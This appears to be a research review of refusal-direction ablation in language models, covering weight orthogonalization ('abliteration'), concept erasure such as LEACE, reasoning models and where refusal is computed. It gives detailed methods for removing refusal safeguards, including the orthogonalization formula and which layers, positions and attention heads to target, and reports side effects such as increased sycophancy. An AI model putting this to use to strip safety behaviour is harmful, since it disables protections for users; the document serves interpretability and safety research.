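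*Beyond Surface Alignment* (2025) uses deletion in generated text for safety training. To make refusal more robust, the method deletes the refusal direction at randomly chosen layers and token positions while training the model to keep refusing. Random deletions could also show which positions matter in a model that has not had this training.

### The best layer differs by position

The reader who found that directions from different template tokens come from different layers suggested that where the model uses the direction depends on the token. Hu and colleagues similarly observed that the layers where copying had an effect became deeper from one token to the next.

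Studies of models that reason in writing before they answer also fit this pattern. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* compares directions taken from the end of the prompt with directions averaged over the written reasoning. In all four of its models, the best layer for the averaged direction was four to eight layers deeper. For one GLM model, *From Latents to Wires* (2026) selected a direction from layer 19 with reasoning switched off, and one from layer 29, at the token that closes the reasoning, with it switched on.

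Some of these differences may reveal little about refusal. *COSMIC* (2025), a paper on selecting refusal directions, examined the five template tokens of Llama 3.1 70B. The scores for the first four peaked between layers 25 and 35, while the score for the last token rose sharply after that. The paper attributes the late rise to the last token's closeness to the model's first output word, and treats directions found there as false positives.

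If the best layer varies by token position, a narrow window of layers chosen for the last token could miss the layers that matter at other positions. Deleting the direction at every layer and position means the experimenter doesn't have to find a separate window for each position.

### Four reasoning models

A reasoning model writes a chain of thought before its answer, which can put thousands of tokens between the request and the reply. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, by Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi, tests whether refusal or compliance is already determined before the chain of thought begins. For each prompt, the researchers sampled five chains of thought and five answers from each chain. A separate model scored every answer from 0 (refusal) to 1 (full compliance).

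| Model | Average spread of scores for one prompt | For one prompt and one chain |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.212 | 0.108 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.230 | 0.118 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.105 | 0.065 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.045 | 0.003 |

The spread is a standard deviation, which tends to be smaller for five answers than for 25, so some of the fall would occur even if the chain of thought had no influence. But on some prompts, the model refused in every answer that followed one chain and complied in every answer that followed another, which is hard to explain by chance. The chain of thought therefore affects the decision.

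The researchers then looked at prompts where the outcome depended heavily on the chain. In the DeepSeek Llama model, the first sentence often determined the outcome, and of two openings with nearly the same meaning, one could lead to consistent refusal and the other to consistent compliance. In GPT-OSS-20B, the outcome developed more gradually.

Deleting a refusal direction at every layer and position made all four models comply more often, but it worked less reliably than in ordinary chat models. On 24 requests that all four normally refused, the average score after deletion ranged from 0.29 to 0.89, with both extremes in the DeepSeek Llama model. The direction taken from its reasoning gave 0.89 and the one taken from the end of its prompt gave 0.29, although both deletions covered every layer and position. In the other three models, the direction taken from the prompt worked slightly better.

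The two directions generally have low cosine similarity, so deleting one leaves most of the other in place. Deleting a single direction at every position may not remove what the model uses at each of them.

The deletion also typically lowered scores on reasoning benchmarks by 5 to 30 percent in relative terms. The average loss in the 2024 chat models was below 1 percent on most standard benchmarks, though these were different tests. Yamaguchi and colleagues did not try deleting the direction at fewer layers or positions, so it is unclear whether deleting it so widely caused the damage.

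### Whether written reasoning carries the decision

A model's own text might preserve a decision to refuse even after the refusal direction r is deleted. Suppose the chain of thought contains the sentence "I should decline this request." This sentence is part of the model's input as it writes the answer. Deleting r removes only one direction from the residual stream at each token, so the model should still be able to use the sentence's meaning, and could refuse because of it.

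This is a hypothesis. It fits the finding that fixing the chain makes the answer more predictable, but the researchers fixed the chain in intact models, which can compute the refusal direction again when they reread a chain that leads to refusal. The finding therefore does not show whether the words would be enough to produce a refusal without the direction. Deletion during the reasoning may also change what the model writes, so the sentence about declining never appears.

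In a direct test, the intact model would first write two chains of thought, one that leads to refusal and one that leads to compliance. The model would then answer after each chain with the direction deleted at every layer and position, including those of the chain. If it still refused after the first and complied after the second, the text would be transmitting the decision by a route other than the deleted direction.

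Evidence also suggests that activations can carry the decision to refuse without any written verdict. When reasoning is off, some models receive an empty reasoning section, which has only opening and closing markers. *When Thinking Backfires* (2025) found attention heads that focus on this section when the model processes harmful requests. Removing them reduced refusal more than removing random heads did. Since the section contains no written reasoning, the heads presumably use something the model has computed at the markers.

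*Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (Yin, Leong and colleagues, 2025) shows that attention can also work against refusal. In several poorly aligned reasoning models, a probe predicted refusal throughout most of the reasoning, but its score fell sharply at the tokens that end the reasoning. Those tokens are nearly the same in every output, so the researchers suspected that attention heads were bringing in information from earlier text. They found a small set of heads that lowered the score, and ablating some of them reduced harmful answers to below 10 percent.

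Weng and colleagues could detect harmfulness at every point they sampled in the reasoning of six models, but found strong writing towards refusal only at the start of the answer. A model could therefore use information about harm to decide to refuse at that point, whether or not its reasoning had stated a decision.

### How good the evidence for every position is

There is better evidence for deleting the direction at several layers than for deleting it at every token position. Researchers have compared the results of deleting it at one layer, at a few layers and at all of them. They don't seem to have published the same comparison for positions, in which they would delete one direction at fixed layers and vary only the token positions where they delete it.

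Most experiments assume that the refusal direction should be deleted at every token position. *Risk and Refusal* (October 2026), a study of how models respond to people who disclose suicidal thoughts, deletes the direction at every layer and position. It compares this with deleting random directions, but not with deleting the same direction at fewer tokens.

Foo and Lee varied the layer but always deleted the direction at every position, even though they had measured it only at the last token. In a follow-up, they recorded how strong the direction was at the last token before the deletion, then added that amount back at all positions. This restored 95 percent of the model's lean towards refusal. They did not test adding it back at the last token alone, which would have shown whether the other positions contributed anything.

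The argument from attention is sound, but it shows only that deleting the refusal direction at the last token alone could fail. In ordinary chat models, the deletion is most likely to be necessary at the template tokens. The case for deleting at the instruction tokens is weaker, because much of the information that later attention heads use from them probably lies outside the refusal direction. Deleting at generated tokens probably matters more in reasoning models, where the decision whether to refuse can form after the prompt ends.

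An experimenter could test this by deleting the direction at every layer for each of the seven combinations of the three token groups. If deleting it at the template tokens alone gave the same result as deleting it at all three groups, few heads in that model would be converting the direction from the instruction into another form, and the usual deletion would cover many more tokens than necessary.

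## What ablation at every layer guarantees and what it costs

Deleting the refusal direction r at every layer and token position guarantees that no component's input contains any of r, whatever the prompt. Narrower deletions don't guarantee this, though they may be enough to stop a model from refusing. There are two ways to delete r everywhere, and under certain conditions they produce exactly the same activations.

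### Two ways to keep a direction out

One way to ablate the refusal direction r is to project it out of the residual stream after every write, without changing the weights. The other, weight orthogonalization, changes the weights so that no component can write along r.

Both use the same matrix. For r of length one, let P = I − rrᵀ, where I is the identity matrix and rrᵀ is the matrix whose entry in row i and column j is rᵢrⱼ. Multiplying a vector by P is directional ablation, because Px = x − r(r·x). A component ends in a matrix W, which turns its internal result t into the vector Wt that it adds to the stream. Orthogonalization replaces W with

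W′ = PW = W − rrᵀW

The component then adds PWt, which has no part along r.

The simplest case is a 2 by 2 identity matrix with r = (0.6, 0.8). Here rrᵀ is ((0.36, 0.48), (0.48, 0.64)), so W′ is ((0.64, −0.48), (−0.48, 0.36)). If t is (2, 1), the original matrix writes (2, 1), and the edited one writes

(0.64 × 2 − 0.48 × 1, −0.48 × 2 + 0.36 × 1) = (0.8, −0.6)

Ablating r from (2, 1) gives the same vector.

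### Why they give the same activations

Arditi and colleagues prove the equivalence for a single write, assuming that the direction was ablated after every earlier write. The result extends to the whole model by induction.

We number the writes at each token position from 0 to n, where write 0 is the embedding. Let yₖ be the stream after write k in the model with repeated projection, and zₖ the stream after write k in the model with edited weights. We claim that yₖ = zₖ and r·zₖ = 0 for every k at every position.

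For write 0, the first model looks up the embedding e and projects it to get Pe. The second model's edited embedding matrix gives Pe directly. The two results are equal and orthogonal to r.

Now suppose the claim holds after write k − 1. Component k reads the same streams in both models, including those of earlier tokens if it is an attention head, so it computes the same t. The first model adds Wt and projects:

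yₖ = P(yₖ₋₁ + Wt) = yₖ₋₁ + PWt

The second step works because yₖ₋₁ has no component along r for P to remove. The second model adds PWt to zₖ₋₁, which equals yₖ₋₁, so the results match. Their shared result is orthogonal to r because yₖ₋₁ and PWt both are. The final streams are therefore the same, so both models give the same probabilities for the next token.

In the toy example, a later write of (0.5, 0.5) turned (0.8, −0.6) into (1.3, −0.1). Projecting out r again gives (0.88, −0.66). With edited weights, the component writes (0.08, −0.06) instead, which leads to the same result.

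The two methods are equivalent only if both cover every write. Deleting r after one layer removes everything written along r up to that point, while editing one layer's weights removes only what that layer would write. In the original five-layer example, deleting r after layer 4 leaves layer 5 with 0 units. Editing only layer 4's weights leaves layer 5 with the 4 units from layers 2 and 3, just enough for refusal.

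A 32-layer model writes 65 times at each position, once for the embedding and twice in each layer. The 2024 paper describes 64 deletions, which cover every write except the last MLP's. Only the final conversion into word scores uses that last write. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026), which studies models that give in after first answering correctly, also projects its direction out of the final output.

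### What the proof assumes

Many components add a fixed vector b, called a bias, to Wt. Repeated projection also removes the r component of b, but editing W leaves b unchanged. An unedited bias of (0.5, 0.5) would add 0.7 units along r at every token. The proof therefore holds only if Pb replaces b, and Arditi and colleagues include output biases in their definition.

The proof also assumes that Wt enters the stream unchanged, but some models normalize it first. Dividing a vector by a scale leaves a projection of zero unchanged, but normalization usually also multiplies each entry by its own learned factor, which can make the projection on r nonzero again. With factors of 1 and 2, (0.8, −0.6) becomes (0.8, −1.2), whose projection on r is −0.48. In such a model, repeated projection would still keep r out of the stream, but orthogonal matrices alone would not. Normalizing a component's input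 does not affect the proof, because both models normalize the same stream.

When *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* calls the two methods "mathematically identical in effect", this is true only under these conditions.

### One direction or a new one at each layer

Keeping r out of the model does not necessarily remove the information that r carries. *LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph et al., 2023) gives an exact condition for removing a concept so that linear predictors cannot detect it. A concept is *linearly guarded* if no linear predictor can achieve a lower loss than a constant guess under any convex loss, including the cross-entropy loss normally used to train probes.

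A concept is linearly guarded exactly when all its classes have the same average activation. Equal averages are enough because the loss is convex, which means that replacing every activation with its class average cannot raise a linear predictor's average loss. If the averages are equal, this replacement makes all the activations identical, so the predictor cannot beat a constant guess.

Ablating the difference in means, r, meets this condition at the layer and token position where the researchers measured r, because it removes the whole difference between the harmful and harmless averages. At another layer, the averages may differ along another direction, and ablating r would then leave part of that difference in place.

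*Geometric Evolution Maps* (2026) reports that concept directions turn substantially while a model is assembling them, with an average cosine similarity of 0.285 between the starting and final directions. At that similarity, an activation along the starting direction would keep 96 percent of its length after the final direction was ablated. Ablation at the best single site never came close to removing a concept completely.

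This seems to favour fitting a separate erasure for each layer. Belrose and colleagues' erasure, LEACE, takes a simple form for two classes:

x′ = x − δ · [δᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ)] / [δᵀΣ⁻¹δ]

Here δ is the difference between the class averages, μ is the overall average, and Σ is the covariance matrix, which describes how the entries of the activations vary together. Like directional ablation, LEACE moves x along δ, but the size of the move depends on the correlations between entries and is calculated relative to the overall average instead of zero. Of all linear edits, with or without a constant shift, LEACE guards the concept with the smallest average squared change.

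### Why concept scrubbing works in order

Belrose and colleagues warn that erasing a concept from every layer may fail if the erasure for each layer is fitted to the unmodified model's activations and all of them are then applied together. Each erasure changes the activations in later layers, but the erasures for those layers were fitted to the original activations.

Suppose the averages of two classes differ by (4, 0) before a layer, and the layer adds a further difference of (0, 3), which it computes from information that the first erasure leaves behind. In the unmodified model, the averages then differ by (4, 3), so a second erasure fitted to that model deletes the direction (0.8, 0.6). But once the first erasure is applied, the difference after the layer is only (0, 3). Deleting (0.8, 0.6) from it leaves (−1.44, 1.92), so the averages are still 2.4 units apart. A second erasure fitted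 after the first was applied would delete (0, 1) and leave no difference.

Concept scrubbing fits an erasure at the first layer, applies it, runs the next layer on the erased activations, and fits the next erasure to the result.

Fitting each layer's direction separately may explain an odd result in the July 2026 replication, where deleting layer 12's direction everywhere lowered the refusal score much more than deleting each layer's own direction. If the author measured all the directions in the unmodified model, the later ones may have been a poor fit for activations already changed by earlier deletions. The induction proof's guarantee also no longer holds when the direction differs between layers, because no single direction is removed from the whole model.

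Belrose and colleagues tested scrubbing on seven language models. They erased part-of-speech information from the input to each block, just after normalization, and measured how well the models predicted text. As a control, they erased random subspaces with the same number of dimensions. The table gives scores for four of the models in bits per byte of text, where lower is better.

| Model | Unmodified | Random erasure | Concept scrubbing | Guessing from token frequency |
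|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.73 | 2.90 |
| LLaMA 30B | 0.62 | 0.62 | 1.96 | 2.90 |
| Pythia 160M | 0.90 | 0.99 | 2.79 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 12B | 0.62 | 0.63 | 3.20 | 2.66 |

The models clearly depend on something that scrubbing removes and random erasure does not. But after scrubbing, three of the four Pythia models, including both in the table, predicted tokens less accurately than a guess based only on how common each token is. Removing part-of-speech information should not erase a model's information about which tokens are common, so some of the damage probably has another cause.

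The choice of erasure method also matters. An older method, SAL, removes the same linear information but changes the activations more, and it raised LLaMA 7B's score to 3.24. Belrose and colleagues point out that they would have overestimated how much the models rely on part of speech if they had used only SAL.

### What can survive

The guarantee about r holds even for nonlinear components, since an MLP can get no information from a projection on r that is exactly zero for every input. Linear guardedness is a weaker guarantee about the concept, because an MLP can use information that a linear predictor cannot.

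For example, suppose all harmless prompts have the value 0 along some other direction, while harmful prompts have the values 1 and −1 equally often. Both groups average 0, so the condition for linear guardedness holds. But two ordinary neurons can compute the absolute value, which separates the groups perfectly. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) gives a similar example, in which a curved boundary still separates two groups after LEACE.

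Removing nonlinear information is harder. Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026) developed a method for it in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* and found that stronger erasure also removed more of the useful information. *Slowing Learning by Erasing Simple Features* (2025), a follow-up by LEACE's first author, tested several methods that also erase quadratic information. All of them backfired in some cases, whereas LEACE reliably made features harder to learn. Belrose and colleagues conjecture that no method can block every nonlinear predictor without damaging the activations, unless its designers know in detail how the data arose.

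Linear erasure may still be enough in some cases. *Analyzing the Inner Workings of Transformers in Compositional Generalization* (2025) used concept scrubbing to remove syntax from models trained for translation and semantic parsing. The paper infers from the effect on performance that the models encoded most of the syntax they used linearly. Translating single words, which needs no syntax, became only slightly less accurate. The paper also checks the removal with linear probes, which could not have detected syntax encoded nonlinearly.

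Even linear information can survive ablation if the direction is badly chosen. In *Refit the Probe*, Jiang (2026) ablated the direction a probe had learned, then trained a new probe, which regained the original accuracy in every case. This does not contradict the theorem, because a probe's direction need not be the one along which the class averages differ. When Jiang used a more thorough erasure, representations that had seemed irrelevant turned out to account for most of the task performance. A model may therefore still need a concept even if ablating one direction has no effect.

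The theorem also applies only to the data used to fit the erasure. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) notes that it may not hold for new data. *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) adds that a model can infer an erased concept from the information that remains.

### Side effects on benchmarks

Arditi and colleagues tested 13 orthogonalized models on six benchmarks. On five of them, covering knowledge, reasoning and mathematics, all the models except Qwen 7B and Yi 34B scored within the 99 percent confidence intervals of their original scores. Qwen 7B had the largest drop, from 48.1 to 41.8 percent on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

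All 13 models scored 1.0 to 5.9 percentage points lower after ablation on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions. Arditi and colleagues suggest that the benchmark comes close to topics that models refuse to discuss, since it asks about conspiracies, stereotypes and misinformation. In their example, a question assumes that the government is hiding alien ships. The original Llama-3 8B corrects the assumption, while the edited model says there is no definitive proof but then suggests motives for a cover-up. The edit may therefore have made the model less willing to challenge a question's assumptions without removing what it knows.

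Part of the loss comes from the choice of direction. Wollschläger and colleagues optimized a direction partly to leave replies to harmless prompts unchanged. Across seven models, ablating it reduced the loss on TruthfulQA by an average of 40 percent compared with ablating the difference in means. The reduction ranged from about 10 percent on Qwen 2.5 3B to about 60 percent on Qwen 2.5 14B. Both directions were ablated at every layer, so the number of layers cannot explain the difference.

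Standard benchmarks can miss other changes. In *SteeringSafety*, Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025) tested three models on a wide range of safety-related behaviour. Suppressing refusal changed nearly everything they measured except performance on GPQA, a set of expert-level science questions. The most consistent effects were more sycophancy and more attempts to prolong conversations. Moral judgement became much worse in Llama-3.1-8B but hardly changed in Qwen-2.5-7B. One method intervenes at a single layer, but it also uses a different reference point, so the study does not show how much of the harm comes from ablating the direction everywhere.

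Fafuła (2026), in *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel*, tested two models on a task that never led to refusals, predicting whether share prices would rise or fall. Versions with the refusal direction removed from their weights (informally, "abliterated" versions) predicted a rise more often than the originals, by 12.2 percentage points in one model and 7.4 in the other. A third party had edited the weights, and Fafuła did not compare them with weights edited along a random direction, so the cause might be the editing in general and not the loss of the refusal direction.

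### Whether a direction matters and where

Deleting the refusal direction r at every layer is a cleaner test than deleting it at one layer, because it includes every layer where r matters and prevents later layers from restoring r. Any refusal that remains does not depend on r.

If refusal does stop, the experimenter still has to show that removing r was the cause. *Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?* (2026) shows why this needs a control. It studies how well models recognize text that an adversary has inserted into their replies. Orthogonalizing the weights against the refusal direction reduced a gap in this recognition, but in Qwen3-14B, orthogonalizing them against random directions reduced it by a similar amount.

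Ablating a direction at every layer and position can change a great deal besides the behaviour under study. As another control, *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* ablates a direction that had already failed validation. The ablation also affects the model's first answer, before the model has had a chance to give in, so the paper compares only questions that the model answered correctly both with and without the ablation.

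Ablating the direction at every layer also makes it hard to tell where the direction matters, because the experimenter sees only the combined effect of all the deletions. For this reason, Foo and Lee ablated one layer per run. Erasing more directions can also make the location harder to identify. Belrose and colleagues compared two methods of erasing part-of-speech information from BERT, one layer at a time. LEACE removed 17 dimensions and did the most harm at layer 11, while the older method used in *Amnesic Probing* removed 360 and did the most harm at layer 6.

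Complete deletion can still be a useful starting point for finding where the model produces the refusal direction. Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu deleted the direction everywhere in Qwen2.5-7B and then restored the original values of selected connections between components. Restoring 699 of the 260,956 connections they considered before layer 15 brought back 99 percent of the direction's lost strength at that layer. They caution that although these connections can rebuild the direction after a complete deletion, others may also produce it in an ordinary run.

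## What the direction's return shows about where refusal is computed

Deleting the refusal direction r at a single layer does not show whether the model computes refusal at that layer. If r comes back afterward, the model may still compute refusal there, and if the refusals stop, it may compute refusal elsewhere. One reason is that "where the model computes refusal" can mean at least four things.

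### Four places in a model

| Place | How to find it |
|---|---|
| Where harmfulness is detectable | Train a probe on the activations at each layer |
| Where components write r | Project each component's output on r |
| Where components read r | Delete r from a component's input and see whether its output changes |
| Where components produce refusal words | Measure how far each component's output favours words such as "Sorry" |

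In the original five-layer example, the layers write 0, 1, 3, 2 and 0 units along r, and layer 5 makes the model refuse if the total is at least 4. Suppose that layer 2 also writes along h, a direction that represents harmfulness, and that layers 3 and 4 use h to set how much they write along r. A probe can then detect harmfulness from layer 2 onwards. Layer 3 writes the most along r, but the total reaches its maximum after layer 4, and layer 5 reads that total and produces the words.

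*Finding Features Causally Upstream of Refusal* (Lee, Breck and Arditi, 2025) sketches a similar sequence for real models, in which early and middle layers compute whether to refuse, middle layers write the result along r, and later layers read it and produce the refusal. The post describes only the second of these steps as reasonably well understood.

To study the first step, the researchers looked for features at layer 5 of Gemma-2-2B that would strengthen r at layer 15. The model normally answers a prompt asking how to get a client to pay for a service. When they added a feature related to fraud at layer 5, the model refused to help with a scam. They tried only three handwritten prompts, but the result suggests that a change ten layers before r is usually measured can determine whether the model refuses.

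### When the direction comes back

If the refusal direction r returns after it is deleted, this shows that later components can write it from what remains in the activations. Researchers have to measure r directly to know that it has returned, because a model can also keep refusing through another direction. The conclusion holds whether the later components write their usual amount of r or write more to compensate for the loss (self-repair).

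The layer before the deletion may still contribute to refusal even if r returns afterward. Deleting r after layer 2 removes what layers 1 and 2 have written along r but leaves everything else they wrote. In the example, h survives, so layers 3 and 4 write their usual 5 units and r returns. Without layer 2, there would be no h for these later layers to convert. Removing layer 2's entire output would show this dependence.

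The direction's return also does not show that the model uses the restored signal. Suppose the example has a sixth layer, which writes 4 units along r. If r is deleted after layer 4, layer 5 has no signal along r to read, so the model complies, even though layer 6 then restores r to 4 units. Deleting r again after it returns would test whether the restored signal matters. If the model refuses with only the first deletion but complies with both, some component was using the restored signal.

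An experiment on a different signal shows how hard it can be to tell whether a model uses something in its stream. In *Decided Upstream, Written Late*, Kompella and Mahajan (2026) added the harmfulness direction at layer 10 of Sarvam-30B, a reasoning model for English and several Indian languages. They then estimated the log-probability of a refusal word from the stream at layer 10 and later layers. The addition raised this estimate by 1.70 at layer 10 and by 0.62 at layer 14, but lowered it by 1.31 at layer 18, the last layer.

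When the direction was added again at every generated token, the model refused 65 percent of the harmful requests it had previously answered. The signal therefore did affect refusal over the course of the reply, although the model seemed to ignore it when only the next word was tested. That test could hardly have detected an influence on later words, because the log-probability at the last layer was about −38 even without the addition, so the model was nowhere near starting a refusal at that point.

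### When one deletion is enough

Foo and Lee found that deleting r in their 28-layer audio model had the largest effect at layer 17. This does not show that layer 17 computes refusal. Suppose the five-layer example had an extra layer that does nothing between layers 4 and 5. Deleting r after this idle layer would remove all 6 units before layer 5 could read them, so the model would comply. A sweep of single deletions would therefore rank the idle layer among the most important in the network.

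A single deletion of r can come too early or too late, so the best layer for it tends to lie between the components that write r and those that read it. That layer may contain neither kind of component.

Research on factual knowledge gives another reason for caution. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) compared where causal tracing, a form of activation patching, locates a fact with how well editing the weights at a given layer changes it. Once the analysis accounted for which layer was edited, the tracing results explained at most another 3.2 percent of the variance in editing success. A layer can therefore be a good place to change a behaviour without being the place that tracing identifies as its source.

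A component that can cause refusal may not be necessary for it. *Refusal mechanisms*, a December 2023 post on Llama 2 7B, reported a small set of attention heads that could make the model refuse harmless requests. Ablating those heads did not stop the model from refusing harmful requests, so the model had other ways to produce a refusal.

### Where information is detectable and where it matters

*EmoRSS* (2026), a paper on unnecessary refusals caused by emotional wording, trains a probe at every layer and identifies the "refusal-sensitive layer" as the one where the probe best separates requests the model refuses from requests it answers. This is a sensible way to find a good signal, but the model may compute the refusal earlier, and it may not use the information at that layer.

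BERT, the word-prediction model, provides an older example. Elazar and colleagues compared how well a probe could detect part of speech at each layer with how much its removal there harmed word prediction:

| Input | Where a probe detects part of speech well | Where removal does the most harm |
|---|---|---|
| Word visible | Every layer (above 80% accuracy) | Layer 11 |
| Word masked | Only towards the last layers | Around layer 3, and at layer 12 |

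Part-of-speech information is easiest to extract from BERT's early layers, which had led to the hypothesis that BERT processes part of speech there. The result for visible words contradicts that hypothesis.

Removing information only at the final layer can also hide that a model used it earlier. Probes of BERT's final layer detected where phrases begin and end with 83 to 85 percent accuracy, compared with about 59 percent for guessing, yet removing this information there slightly improved the prediction of visible words. Elazar and colleagues suspected that BERT had already finished using it. With masked words, removal did the most harm at layers 5 to 7, but this supports their explanation only loosely because they warn against directly comparing the masked and visible versions.

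The harm done by a removal also depends on more than how much the model uses the removed information. With masked words, later layers largely failed to restore the information after an early removal, so the peak around layer 3 may partly reflect poor recovery. Belrose and colleagues found that the layer that seems most important can also change with the erasure method.

A model can detect that a request is harmful without refusing it. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* examined models that accepted harmful requests after fine-tuning. Their activations at the end of the instruction still separated harmful from harmless requests almost as clearly as before, so a probe for harmfulness would have given nearly the same result whether or not the model refused.

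### Recognizing harm and writing refusal

Weng and colleagues measured these two abilities separately in 18 pairs of base and chat models, with 1 to 27 billion parameters. To measure refusal, they converted the stream x at each point into word scores, as if the model had to predict its next word from there. They then calculated the refusal evidence:

E(x) = log(total probability of refusal words / total probability of compliant words)

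A block's writing score is E after the block minus E before it. The researchers averaged this score over harmful prompts and subtracted the average for harmless ones, so the difference is zero for a block that pushes every prompt equally towards refusal.

Early attention blocks contributed most to detecting harm. Adding their output to the residual stream made harmful and harmless prompts easier to tell apart, while adding an MLP's output made little difference or slightly reduced the separation. Chat training did not systematically make harm easier to detect, but it strengthened the MLPs' net contribution towards refusal in all 18 pairs of base and chat models. It strengthened attention's net contribution in only 12. The MLPs' contributions against refusal fell from 78 to 32 percent of their contributions towards it.

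The writing also shifted to later layers. The last quarter of the layers contributed 23.01 percent of the MLPs' positive writing in the median base model and 63.86 percent in the median chat model. However, the chat models received their usual template, while the researchers measured the base models at the end of a plain prompt, so the shift could come partly from the input.

They checked this on six pairs, five of them from the original 18, by giving both models in each pair identical text:

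| Model | Net MLP writing, base → chat | Share from the last quarter, base → chat |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.1 → 6.2 | 25% → 23% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4.9 → 14.7 | 72% → 79% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.7 → 1.1 | 33% → 22% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 3.7 → 4.7 | 50% → 43% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 1.0 → 5.6 | 21% → 61% |
| Gemma-4-12B | −1.7 → 7.8 | 20% → 15% |

The layers wrote the refusal direction more strongly in all six pairs, but the share written by the last quarter of layers rose in only two. Chat training thus seems to strengthen this writing in general, while its concentration in late layers also depends on the chat format.

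The score also favours late layers by design. If a middle layer writes r and a later MLP reads it and turns it into words like "Sorry", the score attributes the whole effect to the later MLP, unless r itself makes those words more likely. In a check on three chat models with four word lists, the last MLP made the largest contribution in 11 of the 12 cases. No later layer can read what that MLP writes, so this result shows where the words appear.

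### Resetting the later MLPs

The experiment in which Weng and colleagues reset the outputs of later MLPs tested whether recognition and writing are connected. They used matched pairs of harmful and harmless prompts. While the model processed one prompt, they replaced the outputs of a few attention blocks with those from the other, at the position that predicts the first word of the reply. This changed the final refusal evidence from E₀ to E₁. They then made the same replacement but reset a few later MLPs to their outputs from the unmodified run, which gave E₂. The share of the effect that the reset removed is

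(E₁ − E₂) / (E₁ − E₀)

If the replacement raises the evidence from 0 to 10 and the reset brings it down to 4, the reset has removed 60 percent of the increase. The table shows the results of inserting attention outputs from harmful prompts into harmless ones, with layers numbered from 0. The control was to reset a random set of the same number of later MLPs.

| Model | Layers in the model | Chosen MLPs | Effect removed | Random MLPs | Effect removed |
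|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32 | 14–18 | 64% | 14, 15, 17, 22, 25 | 49% |
| Qwen3-8B | 36 | 21–23 | 65% | 32, 33, 35 | 30% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 48 | 32–35 | 82% | 29, 32, 40, 45 | 74% |

The replies changed too. Gemma-4-12B refused 14 of 100 harmless prompts normally, 58 after the attention replacement, and 16 when the later MLPs were also reset. Much of the effect in these models passes through the later MLPs. But in Qwen3.5-9B, resetting them removed only 19 percent of the effect in one direction of the swap and 11 percent in the other, so the pathway differs between models.

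Resetting the random sets removed nearly as much in Gemma-4-12B, so the effect is hard to tie to particular MLPs there. Qwen3-8B gives the clearest evidence about depth because its random set happened to contain three of the last four MLPs. Resetting that set removed less than half as much as resetting layers 21 to 23. All the chosen MLPs in the table lie before the last quarter of the network. Most of the visible writing may happen in late layers, but much of the causal path runs through earlier MLPs, whose output also changes the input to all later layers.

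### The start of the answer

Weng and colleagues measured how much the MLPs in six reasoning models wrote towards refusal, summed over all layers. This total stayed low during the reasoning, then jumped to a median of 16.76 at the position that predicts the first word of the answer. With reasoning switched off, it was still 13.94 at that position, so the jump does not require written reasoning.

This shows when the models produce refusal words, but whether they will refuse may be determined earlier. Halfway through a chain of thought, the next word is unlikely to begin an answer, so the score detects little even if the model is already going to refuse. In the DeepSeek Llama model that Yamaguchi and colleagues studied, the first sentence of the reasoning often determined whether the model refused.

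### How middle and late layers could both matter

In Qwen 1.8B, which has 24 layers, deleting r at layers 14 to 17 worked about as well as deleting it everywhere, and deletions that started later hardly reduced refusal. Even deleting r throughout the last quarter of the model, layers 18 to 23, had little effect, although results from other chat models suggest that most of r is written there.

The two findings are compatible because they concern different quantities. Arditi and colleagues removed the activations' component along r, while Weng and colleagues measured support for refusal words. Middle layers may read r and write the result along other directions, which late MLPs then turn into words. The late MLPs would then no longer need r. This explanation combines results from different models, since Weng and colleagues did not test Qwen 1.8B.

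The late change can lie along other directions, as it does in Sarvam-30B. Kompella and Mahajan computed a harmfulness direction from the prompt by difference in means, much as Arditi and colleagues find r, and compared it with the difference between the residual stream when the model refuses and when it complies. The length of this difference grew from 2.2 at layer 4 to 81.7 at layer 18, but its cosine similarity to the harmfulness direction never exceeded 0.10 in absolute value. Some of the growth may only reflect the stream getting longer, but the low similarity means that deleting the harmfulness direction in late layers would leave nearly all of the difference in place.

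Zhong and Li (2026) conclude in *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* that late layers can keep a model from expressing a refusal it has already computed.

To test the proposed hand-over, one could delete r only in the middle window of a model and, in a separate run, only in the last quarter of its layers. If the late MLPs stopped writing towards refusal under the first deletion but not the second, they would depend on r only through what the middle layers compute from it. If the second deletion also weakened their writing, they would be reading r directly. Foo and Lee's late deletions still lowered the margin in favour of refusal, which suggests that some models use r in both ways.

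### Refusal and deflection in Gemma-2-9B-IT

*Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (November 2026) examined how intervening at different depths changes the form of a refusal. It switched off 250 sparse-autoencoder features at a single layer (9, 20 or 31 of 42), choosing features that were more active on one kind of prompt than on neutral ones. This intervention is broader and less exact than deleting a direction, and its results don't show what deletion at every layer would do.

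The prompts were either harmful requests or questions about the model's hidden instructions, such as its system prompt. A judge model sorted the replies into formal refusals, deflections (which avoid the request without openly refusing) and neither. The table gives the percentages in that order.

| Layer of the intervention | Harmful requests | Questions about hidden instructions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 / 0 / 0 | 65 / 35 / 0 |
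| 9 | 95 / 5 / 0 | 45 / 40 / 15 |
| 20 | 70 / 5 / 25 | 40 / 50 / 10 |
| 31 | 75 / 15 / 10 | 50 / 40 / 10 |

At layer 20, most of the refusals lost on questions about hidden instructions became deflections, while most of those lost on harmful requests became neither refusals nor deflections. At layer 31, three of the five refusals lost on harmful requests became deflections, which would fit the decision not to help being largely settled by that layer, with the wording still being computed. But each cell covers only 20 prompts, so one reply changes the rate by 5 percentage points, and the rates without any intervention also varied by that much between runs.

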